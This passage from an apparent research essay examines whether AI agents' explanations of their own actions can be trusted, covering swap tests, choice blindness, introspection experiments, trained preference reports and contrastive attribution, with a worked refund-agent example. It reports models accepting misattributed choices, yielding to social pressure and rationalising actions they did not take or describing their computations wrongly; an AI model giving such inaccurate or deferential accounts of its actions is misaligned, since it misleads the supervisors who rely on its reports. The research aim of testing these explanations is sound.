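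Reasoning isn't always more helpful than an explanation. In Hong and Roth's study with human participants, explanations written afterwards helped the language-model judges slightly more than reasoning did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen 3 models gave to users were more helpful than their full reasoning, which was over five times as long. The relevant factors may have been harder to find in the longer text.

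### From average gains to a single answer

An average gain doesn't show that any particular explanation is right. In the study of encyclopaedia passages, Llama 3's after-the-fact explanations changed 90 of the observer's 1,204 predictions from wrong to right and 51 from right to wrong. A supervisor with only one of these explanations couldn't tell whether it had made the prediction better or worse.

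The average gain may also not hold for other kinds of cases. Explanations from Qwen3-8B had a normalized gain of 29% in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. *Would this change your answer?* tested the same model on different tasks, with five observers as strong as Claude Opus 4.8, and found that its explanations didn't help them. Explanations from a much larger Qwen model didn't help either. Training the models to predict the effects of edits made their explanations more specific, which helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the specific claims were often wrong. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks may explain why its results conflict with the earlier ones. An agent's work also differs from predicting heart disease from a list of symptoms, so an agent's explanations need to be tested separately.

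Some of the gain may also come from observers predicting more often that the model will keep its answer. Without explanations, all five observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* predicted too many switches. When Qwen 3 32B was the observer, it wrongly predicted a switch in 38.8% of the cases where the model had kept its answer. Explanations reduced this to 20.4%, and its overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If the models kept their answers in about 65% of the pairs, the drop in these errors would account for the whole rise, and the explanations would have made this observer no better at recognising real switches. For Gemini 3 Flash, the models would have to have kept their answers in about 89% of the pairs for the drop to account for its whole gain, so the explanations probably did help it predict when the models switch. Correctly predicting that a change makes no difference is useful,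 but an observer could do so just because the explanation sounds firm.

All seven datasets had only two options, whereas the invented refund agent has three. This agent tends to refund upset customers and ask calm ones for a receipt, so "The customer was upset" would help an observer predict which of those two actions it takes. The explanation would therefore have a positive simulatability gain, even though distress can't explain why the agent refunded rather than escalated. If the test recorded only whether the agent gave a refund, the explanation would pass and nobody would notice that it answered a question about a different foil.

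## Explanations of swapped or randomly sampled choices

An agent could write each explanation to fit whatever action the transcript shows. To check for this, the supervisor can change the recorded action and leave everything that led to it alone. In the transcript of the kettle complaint, she replaces the command "refund" with "escalate" and asks the agent why it escalated. The complaint, the price and the instructions are unchanged, so whatever caused the refund is still there, but nothing in the agent caused the escalation.

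Suppose the agent replies that the customer was furious and needed a human to calm her down. This sounds as good as anything it wrote about the refund, yet it describes a decision the agent never made. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If the agent confidently defends 95% of its own actions and 95% of the swapped ones, the supervisor can't use a confident defence to tell whether the agent chose the action. If it still defends 95% of its own actions but only 19% of the swapped ones, a defence is five times as likely for a real action. Even then, the defence is only evidence that the agent chose the action, and doesn't show why.

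### Choice blindness in people

People often fail this kind of test. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choices by citing supposed differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position. Because the pairs were identical, position made the difference, as it does for an agent that sends complaints to the first name on a list.

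In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

Wu repeated the experiment with 50 online workers, who picked the better of two chatbot responses in each of 20 trials. In four of those trials, the next page showed the rejected response as the worker's choice and asked them to justify it. The workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps. Of the 182 justifications for the swaps they missed, 42 cited something in the swapped-in response, 71 were too vague to match to either response, and 69 fitted the response the worker had originally picked. One worker, for example, praised details about Columbus that appeared only in the original choice. So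 a person can miss a swap and still give a reason that may have led to the real choice. Language models did most of the sorting of justifications, so the exact split is uncertain.

### Telling models they chose the other answer

Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model picked the better response and explained why, then received one of three follow-ups:

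- **Misattribution:** the user calmly says the model preferred the other response and asks what makes it stronger.
- **Social pressure:** the user names the model's choice correctly, but says the other response is much better and the model should reconsider.
- **Control:** the user names the choice correctly and asks for more detail, in the same words as the misattribution.

Nine of the 15 models accepted a misattributed choice as their own at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one response "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after the user said the model had preferred it. Models gave in to social pressure much more often, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across 13 models. Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had mixed misattribution into their pressure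 condition.

The models seem to have done much better than the human participants, but the two tests aren't comparable. The models could notice the mistake just by rereading their first answers, which stayed in the conversation, while the human participants couldn't look back at their choices.

Wu made the test harder by having the models give only a label, "A" or "B", in their first answer. Acceptance of misattributed choices rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract describes a surge from near zero to over 50%. That fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the whole group, since six models still detected nearly every misattribution. The label remained in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could have checked it and may just have gone along with the user.

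Wu also reports that models accepted misattributions more readily when their original preference was weak. However, the study counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the response that human annotators rejected. A model can disagree with annotators and still have a strong preference, so this result doesn't show that models accept swaps more readily when they barely prefer one response over the other.

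### Changing the record itself

Editing the model's own earlier answer is closer to what Johansson and colleagues did with faces. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings, then inserted text favouring the other option as if the model had written it. Later, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

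Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the insertion method, and never denied writing text it had written. It also often resisted an insertion without detecting it. When the researchers fabricated a whole earlier answer and asked for a final choice, the model moved away from its preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the fabricated answer as its own.

Detection depended heavily on style. Anthropic's models noticed inserted reasoning much more often after another model had reworded it. In transcripts of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. A one-word command like "escalate" has almost no style, so an agent could easily miss a swapped command even if it would notice a swapped paragraph. Models almost never objected when the researchers only asked them to continue an altered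 conversation, so an agent that doesn't mention a swap might still detect it if asked.

Some models do seem to use more than the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but forced it to say a random word instead. When they asked if it had meant to say the word, it usually called it an accident. They then repeated the test, but added an internal representation of the forced word to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) before the word appeared. The model now accepted the word as intentional more often, and made up a reason for thinking of it. Adding the same representation after the word didn't have this effect.

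The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. But the planted idea hadn't produced the word, because the researchers had forced the word as well. In Davidson's terms, the model had something like an intention to say the word, but that intention didn't cause it to say the word.

### Identical states and different choices

Sampling can also produce an action that the model's internal state had not determined. In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that this limits what an explanation can report. When a model's parameters are fixed, the text so far determines its internal state, and so the probability of each next token. If two runs have the same text up to the action, they have the same state, so any reason present in one is also present in the other and cannot explain why one run refunded and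 the other escalated.

Shkolnikov tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with a guessing game. The prompt gave the model ten numbered options and the instruction, "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The test program wrote "DONE" itself, so every run reached the same state. Later, the model had to name its choice.

| What the earlier text contained | What the model later reported |
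|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose | Answers spread across the ten options |
| A statement that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice the model had made by sampling | That choice, in about 99% of cases |
| Option 8 and a reason for choosing it | The supplied reason, when asked why |

In the first case, the models named a secret choice even though they had not made one in any run. Luo and colleagues had earlier asked models for their secret several times and interpreted the changing answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the models had no choice to remember, and almost none when they had one.

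The models' explanations matched whichever option had been sampled. This is weak evidence that the models were rationalising, because each explanation had to begin with "I chose index N because" and the scoring relied on the number the model filled in. The paper gives no separate figures for the explanations and little detail about the reasons in them.

When their instructions already included a reason for the choice, the models reported it, so they don't always make up a new one. But they only had to read it. That reason, that option 8 was even-numbered, was also a poor contrastive answer. It might explain why the model chose 8 rather than 7, but not why it chose 8 rather than 6.

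### What can still be explained

When an agent samples its actions, "Why did you refund rather than escalate?" combines two questions. If the agent refunds in 70% of runs and escalates in 25%, its reasons can explain those rates, but only the random draw can explain why this run ended in a refund.

The difference matters most when the agent takes the less likely action. Suppose it escalates a complaint that mentions the customer's journalist brother. In this invented example, the agent refunds 70% of the time and escalates 25% of the time when the brother is mentioned, compared with 90% and 5% when he isn't. His contrastive effect on escalating rather than refunding is ln(25/70) − ln(5/90), or about 1.9, so he is a discriminating reason for escalating, even though the agent was still more likely to refund. A good answer would be that the brother made escalation much more likely, but that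 the agent escalated partly by chance. "I escalated because her brother is a journalist" would leave the supervisor thinking that the agent usually escalates such complaints.

Shkolnikov also shows that a model can give an answer to which it assigned a lower probability than the alternative. The two models answered yes-or-no questions about a 20-line equipment log, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling settings allowed a false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. About one in five answers sampled in those cases was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. If someone asked the model why it had answered "no" in such a case, "I miscounted" would be the wrong explanation.

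A model may still settle on something before it starts writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food", 50 times each. The chat version returned to the same few topics far more often than the version without chat training.

They also had the model describe a specific topic, such as haggis, and inserted the first few words of that description as the start of its answer to the open-ended prompt. When they asked the model whether someone had supplied the start of its answer, its probability of saying yes ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five prompts. The researchers then replaced the stored intermediate results from the user's message with those from a message that had asked about that topic. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the prompts and to 0.16 for the fifth.

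A model's state before it writes can therefore contain something like a plan. That plan could explain why nearly every run discusses the same food, but not why one run discusses a different food, because every run starts with the same plan.

For agents that reason before acting, Shkolnikov's argument applies only up to the first token at which two runs differ. After that, the runs' states differ too, and the written reasoning may explain why the agent acted differently in each run.

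### Preferring an answer because it is one's own

Seeing its own earlier action can change a model's preferences. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and could change its answer. It did so 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". When it could see its first answer, it changed it only if the advice opposed that answer.

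This effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. In that case, Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the effect depended on the answer appearing to be Gemma's own, not just on its being visible.

The model didn't always defend the answers attributed to it, though. In another experiment, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer. Models may be less likely to reject a swapped action when no choice is obviously correct, as when deciding whether to refund or escalate.

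After a refund, the supervisor may therefore see a different preference from the one that led the agent to issue it. An agent that had a 70% chance of refunding might look almost certain to do so once the refund is on record. Its explanation may then leave out the factors that had favoured escalating.

### What a failed swap test leaves open

An agent that defends a swapped action may just be deferring to the supervisor. The question "Why did you escalate?" presupposes that the agent escalated, and Wu's models often abandoned their own choices when a user disagreed. But deferring to an opinion is different from accepting a false claim about the past, since models that reliably corrected calm misattributions still gave in to pressure. The agent may also trust the transcript, which is sensible because transcripts are usually accurate.

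I think the test has a more basic problem. Suppose the agent doesn't reason before acting, and the supervisor changes "refund" to "escalate" and runs the model on the edited transcript from the beginning. The edited transcript is identical to one in which the agent really sampled "escalate", and by Shkolnikov's own argument, the model's state is identical too. Even an agent with perfect insight into its state would therefore explain the swapped escalation the same way as a real one. If it escalates such complaints 25% of the time, we shouldn't expect it to notice the swap.

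The test is more informative when the agent would almost never take the swapped action. An agent with access to its earlier preferences could say that the action looks wrong, as Claude Opus 4.1 often did with random words. If an agent instead defends an action it had a one in 10,000 chance of taking, it is probably making up a reason to fit the record.

Even so, failing on swapped actions wouldn't prove that the agent's explanations of its real actions are false. The agent might report real reasons when it has them and invent reasons when it doesn't. It might also explain a swapped action by naming something that does affect its choices. For example, the supervisor might swap in an escalation, and the agent might cite the journalist brother mentioned in the complaint. The brother didn't cause that escalation, because the supervisor typed it herself. But if removing him from the complaint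 lowers the agent's probability of escalating from 25% to 5%, then mentioning him does make the agent more likely to escalate.

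## Comparing stated reasons with known weights and internal computations

The tests so far judge an explanation by what the model does, so the supervisor never knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers can get closer to knowing it in two ways. They can train known preferences into a model and ask it to report them, or they can measure which of the model's internal computations made the difference between the fact and the foil.

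### Preferences trained into a model

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. Each character made only one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height, and left the weights out of the training data. The character chose the option with the higher total after multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results, so a negative weight on ceiling height meant that Macbeth preferred lower ceilings.

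Each model then made 5,000 new choices. The researchers estimated the weight it now gave each attribute from these choices, using logistic regression, a statistical method for finding how much each attribute shifts the odds of a choice. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In new sessions, the models considered further decisions and reported how heavily they weighed each attribute without stating a choice, so they couldn't infer their weights from choices they had just made.

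The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models answered the same questions without having learned the characters' tastes, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos doesn't explain the result. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights.

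A second round of training, on correct reports for half the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

A supervisor would be more interested in preferences that nobody deliberately trained into the model. For 100 new characters whose tastes the models had to imagine, the second round of training raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. But a model could do fairly well on this test by reporting what most people want, since that is probably also what it chooses. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. For a character who dislikes noise, an untrained model might give noise a weight of +80 to show that it matters a lot, when the correct sign is negative (−80).

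Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model on choices might also teach it to describe those choices correctly without introspecting. The models also always spoke for a character, so they may have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings much the same way they learned that he is Scottish. Either possibility would make trained-in preferences easier to report than an agent's ordinary ones.

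### From weights to a contrastive answer

Suppose the refund agent weighs three attributes when it chooses an action, and each action has a value from 0 to 1 on each attribute.

| | Weight | Refund | Escalate | Ask for a receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the customer | 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Settles the matter quickly | 40 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Saves the shop money | 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

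To answer a contrastive question, the supervisor multiplies each weight by the difference between the two actions:

contribution = weight × (fact's value − foil's value)

| | Refund rather than escalate | Refund rather than ask |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts the customer | 0 | 30 |
| Settles the matter quickly | 28 | 20 |
| Saves the shop money | −15 | −20 |
| Total | 13 | 30 |

Comforting the customer has the largest weight, but it doesn't affect the choice between refunding and escalating because both actions comfort the customer equally well. A correct answer to "Why did you refund rather than escalate?" would be "Refunding settled the matter faster, which outweighed the cost." If the question is instead "Why did you refund rather than ask for a receipt?", comfort contributes the most.

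If the agent's choices follow a logistic model, the total is proportional to the log odds of the fact over the foil. If ten points make one unit of log odds, the odds of refunding rather than escalating are e^1.3, or about 3.7 to 1. If both actions had been equally quick, the total would have been −15 and the odds about 0.2 to 1. So the contribution of speed is also its contrastive effect, if "without the reason" means "with the two options equal on that attribute".

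Fairly accurate reported weights can still give the wrong answer. If the agent reported weights of 60, 30 and 70, these would correlate with the true weights at 0.72, about as well as the reports from Plunkett and colleagues' models after the second round of training. But speed would contribute 21 and money −21, so the supervisor would conclude that the agent had no preference between refunding and escalating.

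### Preferences nobody trained in

A supervisor can also estimate an agent's weights without asking it to explain itself. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) randomly varies job candidates' attributes and has a model score how well each candidate fits a job. Because the attributes vary independently, a regression gives each one's average causal effect on the score.

Freedman and Toni (2026) compared weights estimated from models' choices with what the models said about those choices in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, chose between two options, both with and without reasoning first. In one theme, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model gave its choice and the attribute it said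 had mattered most, in the form "A. Safety."

The researchers estimated each model's weights from its choices on 400 problems. They then predicted its choices on 100 new problems by multiplying these weights by the differences between the options, as in the refund example. They treated the attribute that contributed most to each predicted choice as the driver of that choice.

The predictions matched 80.4% of the models' choices, but the models named the factor calculated to have driven the choice only 61.0% of the time. That second rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, the models almost never named that attribute.

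The 61% partly reflects how the answers were scored. The calculated driver always favours the predicted choice, so when the prediction is wrong, a model that names an attribute favouring its actual choice can't match it. If models always named such an attribute, they matched the driver in about 76% of the correctly predicted cases. But a model could also score much higher than 25% by picking any attribute on which its option was better, because at most three of the four can favour that option. It seems that these models had some ability to say what separated the options, but that a single answer was often wrong.

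Some models may not have a stable set of weights to report. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models judge how much a person would pay for various things. If she would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' answers broke this kind of rule, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function (a value for each option) can faithfully summarise them.

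Those judgments were about a user's preferences, not the models' own choices, but an agent could have the same problem. If it gives the amount more weight when the customer is angry, no single weight will be right for every complaint.

### Measuring the contrast inside the model

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", the small language model GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution often gives most of the credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying".

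In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) changed the methods to take a foil. The word "dog" makes "barking" more likely relative to the foil "crying". When the foil is "walking", the important word is "stop", because people usually stop something unwelcome.

A model turns each input token into a list of numbers. The gradient of a possible next token's score tells researchers how much that score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Yin and Neubig take the gradient of the difference between two scores and combine it with the token's own numbers:

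contribution of a token = gradient of (fact's score − foil's score) · token's numbers

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Anything that raises both scores equally drops out, as comfort did in the refund example. A slower version blanks out each token in turn and measures how much the score difference falls. If the scores are logits, the raw numbers the model converts into probabilities, their difference is exactly the log odds between fact and foil, so the slower version measures each token's contrastive effect.

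In a study with ten graduate students, Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict which of two words GPT-2 favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient attribution and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The gain is small, given that the students saw an explanation of the same output they were predicting.

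The method that Jacovi and colleagues used to study word overlap works at the other end of the model. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and the class's score is the sum of these weights multiplied by the numbers in the model's internal representation of the input. The log odds between two classes therefore depend only on the difference between their weights:

log odds = (fact's weights − foil's weights) · internal representation

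Jacovi and colleagues keep the part of the representation that lies along this difference and discard the rest, which supports both classes equally. This is the same calculation as in the refund example, but with internal numbers in place of attributes.

They applied it to a model that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Erasing information about gender had a contrastive effect of 0.804, out of a maximum of 1, when the model chose "paralegal" rather than "attorney". The next largest effect they list was 0.225, for "professor" rather than "teacher". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. If this model could explain itself and cited the person's legal work, it would be giving a reason that applies to both professions. A true answer to why it chose "paralegal" rather than "attorney" would have to include the person's gender.

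### Where attribution goes wrong

These measurements can also miss concepts that the model used. Jacovi and colleagues' erasure method removes only information that a simple linear classifier could find in the last layer. If erasing a concept has no effect, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer. And researchers can test only the concepts they think of.

Gradients measure the effect of small changes, so they can mislead when a reason is far more than sufficient. For the $400 coffee machine with no receipt, neither a slightly lower price nor a slightly less obvious gap in the records would make a refund likely, so both could have gradients near zero. Blanking out one at a time would also fail to reveal their influence, because the other would still be enough to prevent the refund.

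Attribution is also harder to use on agents that reason before acting. If the agent has written "I can settle this myself", attribution will probably trace the refund mostly to that sentence. The supervisor would then have to run attribution again on the sentence to find out what in the complaint led the agent to write it.

### How a model adds and how it says it adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's account of its own arithmetic with the computations researchers found inside it. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit, which combined to give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

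The model's explanation is wrong about its method, but how wrong depends on the foil. If someone asks why the model answered 95 rather than 96, only the last digit matters, and "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is close to what the model computed. If they ask why it answered 95 rather than 85, the schoolbook answer is that it carried the 1, but the model seems to have ruled out 85 by estimating the size of the sum, without carrying. A user who believed the explanation would look for the wrong kind of mistake in other sums.

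Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Similarly, an agent trained on thousands of polite accounts of why shops give refunds may imitate those accounts when it explains a refund, even if it reached the decision another way. However, the arithmetic evidence comes from a single sum, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may produce artefacts.

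In 2026, Anthropic reported that a small set of Claude's internal patterns has a special role. It compared them to the brain activity that people can describe and reason with, as opposed to unconscious processing. If self-explanations can draw only on such patterns, a model might accurately report one consideration but miss another that lies outside them. This is speculative, but it would explain why self-explanations can be right about some things and wrong about others.

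An accurate account of the internals may not give the supervisor a reason she would recognise, either. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations of numbers. A person might picture months on a circle to work out what comes six months after August, but few would give that as their reason for answering "February". Similarly, learning that some internal feature favoured a refund doesn't help the supervisor until someone finds out what in the complaint activates it.

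### Training models to report the measurements

If models don't report their internal workings by default, researchers can train them to do so using measurements of those workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in several ways in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers recorded how it answered without the hint, then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be. This suits contrastive questions because the new answer is the foil that the model would have chosen without the hint.

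In another task, they replaced part of the model's internal activity on one input with its activity on a similar input, such as a sentence about Rome instead of Paris. The copy had to predict the effect on the answer. These are the shares of predictions that were right about both whether the answer changed and how:

| | Hint removed | Internal activity replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
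| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the true share was roughly half. Training helped considerably, and Qwen learned to explain Qwen better than Llama did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

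Qwen's advantage on the hints has a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. Llama can't do this as well because its own answer would often differ from Qwen's. As with a model that calls a fresh copy of itself, a correct prediction made this way wouldn't show any insight into the original decision. Qwen's advantage in predicting the effects of replacing internal activity is harder to explain this way, but it was smaller.

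The training can also pass on errors in the measurements. In Li and colleagues' third task, the trained models described what activates a model's internal features, and some of the reference descriptions were so noisy that the trained models beat them on one measure. The researchers say that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases.

A trained model may also learn to give correct reports for the wrong reason. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. The report depends on something that tends to accompany the internal signal it is supposed to describe, rather than on the signal itself. For example, an agent could learn to say "because of the amount" whenever a complaint mentions a large sum, whether or not the amount affected the choice.

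Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training on self-reports led to causal bypass. To fix this, they artificially changed an internal value, such as the activation of a single neuron, and trained the model to report the changed value. This made its reports more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data. A single neuron's activation is very different from a reason for refunding a customer, but training a model to report either one has to include cases in which the usual clue does not match the real cause.

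### When a report matches the internals

A model's report can match an internal measurement even if the report isn't based on the model's internals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. Models did better than chance, but this did not by itself show introspection, because simple classifiers given only the input, before the model had processed it, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels that depended on the model's internal activity but not on the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

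Researchers can rule out clues in the input by changing the model's internal activity and leaving the text alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added the internal pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the model sometimes reported something unusual and occasionally named the concept, and production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern.

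Singh and colleagues doubt that this shows a model monitoring its own states. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and four open-weight models often mistook these for injections. The models may have detected only that something was odd.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying what it was. Answering a contrastive question requires identifying the influence. If an agent says only that something unusual affected it, the supervisor still doesn't know whether this favoured refunding or escalating.

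Researchers can directly study how an internal state leads to a report. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activity at one position in the input and asked it which position they had changed, if any. By intervening on internal components, they found some that affect whether the model reports a disturbance and others that affect which position it names. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it connects the report to the state it describes. Nobody seems to have traced how a reason behind an ordinary choice leads to a report of that reason, and a disturbance inserted by an experimenter may be easier to notice than the considerations that normally lead an agent to act.

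Asking for a numerical rating instead of a verbal explanation doesn't avoid these problems. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines models' numerical ratings of their own internal states. Pushing a model's internal activity in an emotional direction moved its ratings as expected, so the ratings depended on something internal. But they weren't specific to the intended state, and there was no strong evidence that they tracked the model's state before the question. If the supervisor asks the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how much the $40 price mattered, the number may reflect how the agent evaluates the price when it reads her question, rather than how much the price mattered when it issued the refund.

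## How to test a contrastive answer about an agent's action

The supervisor can rerun her agent, so she doesn't have to judge its answer by the wording alone. Suppose she asks why it refunded the $40 kettle rather than escalating the complaint, and it replies, "The amount was under my refund limit." She can test this in six steps:

1. State the foil in the question.
2. Turn the answer into a conditional claim about what the agent would have done.
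3. Rerun the agent from the same point with only the stated factor changed.
4. Compare the odds between fact and foil before and after the change.
5. Repeat the comparison for other foils, and remove several reasons together.
6. Add controls for chance, general knowledge and rationalisation.

Published studies support most of the controls, as well as stating the foil, rerunning a model on an edited input, and removing reasons together. The other parts are proposed extensions of those methods, and the full sequence is untried.

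### Stating the foil

An agent asked "Why did you refund the money?" has to guess the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people make such guesses. They wrote 15 short vignettes, three versions each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The questioner might mean why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The versions differed in who wanted cooler air, which method worked better, and whether it was hotter inside or outside.

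The 200 participants were in four groups. One group picked the question they thought the questioner had in mind. The other three picked, respectively, the event that could happen next, the event closest to what had happened, and the event that could have happened instead. Across the 45 answer options, people's choice of foil (the alternative implied by the question) correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). The three kinds of judgment overlapped a lot, but what could have happened instead was still the best predictor when the researchers combined them. People seem to use the event to work out what would have surprised the questioner. For example, once they know that Sally went to the trouble of cooling the room, they may wonder why she didn't use the more effective air conditioning.

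Four language models did the same tasks, answering with a single letter. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral 7B's in 6 and Qwen 2.5 7B's in 5. Guessing would match in about 5. The models' judgments of what could have happened instead also poorly predicted the foils they chose. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions. Newer models, or models that can reason before answering, might do better, but a supervisor can easily state the foil by adding "rather than escalate" to the question.

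The agent may still answer about a different foil. As a quick check, the supervisor can ask it which alternative it is comparing the refund with.

### From an answer to a claim

The supervisor should first turn the agent's answer into a claim she can test. For example, "The amount was under my refund limit" implies "Had the amount exceeded my limit, I would have escalated." Because the agent samples its actions, she should take this to mean that escalating would have become more likely relative to refunding. She should write the claim down before she reruns anything, or she may read the answer in whichever way fits the results. An answer such as "I wanted to do right by the customer" yields no claim to test, so she can ask which part of the complaint or the agent's instructions would have had to be different for it to escalate. If the agent can't name one, it hasn't answered the question.

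*Would this change your answer?* puts claims in a similar form. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then has a second model investigate the cause by editing the prompts. Each claim describes the behaviour, its rate on the original prompt, and an edit, and predicts that the edit will change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. Before the experiments, the pipeline fixes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, so the second model can't redefine it partway through. The supervisor needs the same kind of rule for ambiguous cases, such as a run in which the agent both refunds the money and escalates.

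However, CHIVE's claims compare a behaviour with everything else the model might have done, not with a named foil. In the earlier invented example, such a claim about the customer's distress would be true, even though distress had no effect on whether the agent refunded rather than escalated. This is the reason to measure the odds against a named foil instead.

### Wang's standard

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, deals with a neighbouring problem, which is how far to trust language models' explanations of decisions made by people. Wang argues that predicting a choice, offering a plausible reason for it and explaining it are three different achievements, and that researchers often take success at the first two as evidence of the third. Before crediting a model with an explanation, they should do four things:

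- name the target, meaning the feature of the decision that the explanation is supposed to capture
- rule out weaker systems that could pass the same test by predicting or rationalising
- choose a test that suits the target
- limit the claim to the task, population and level of analysis they tested

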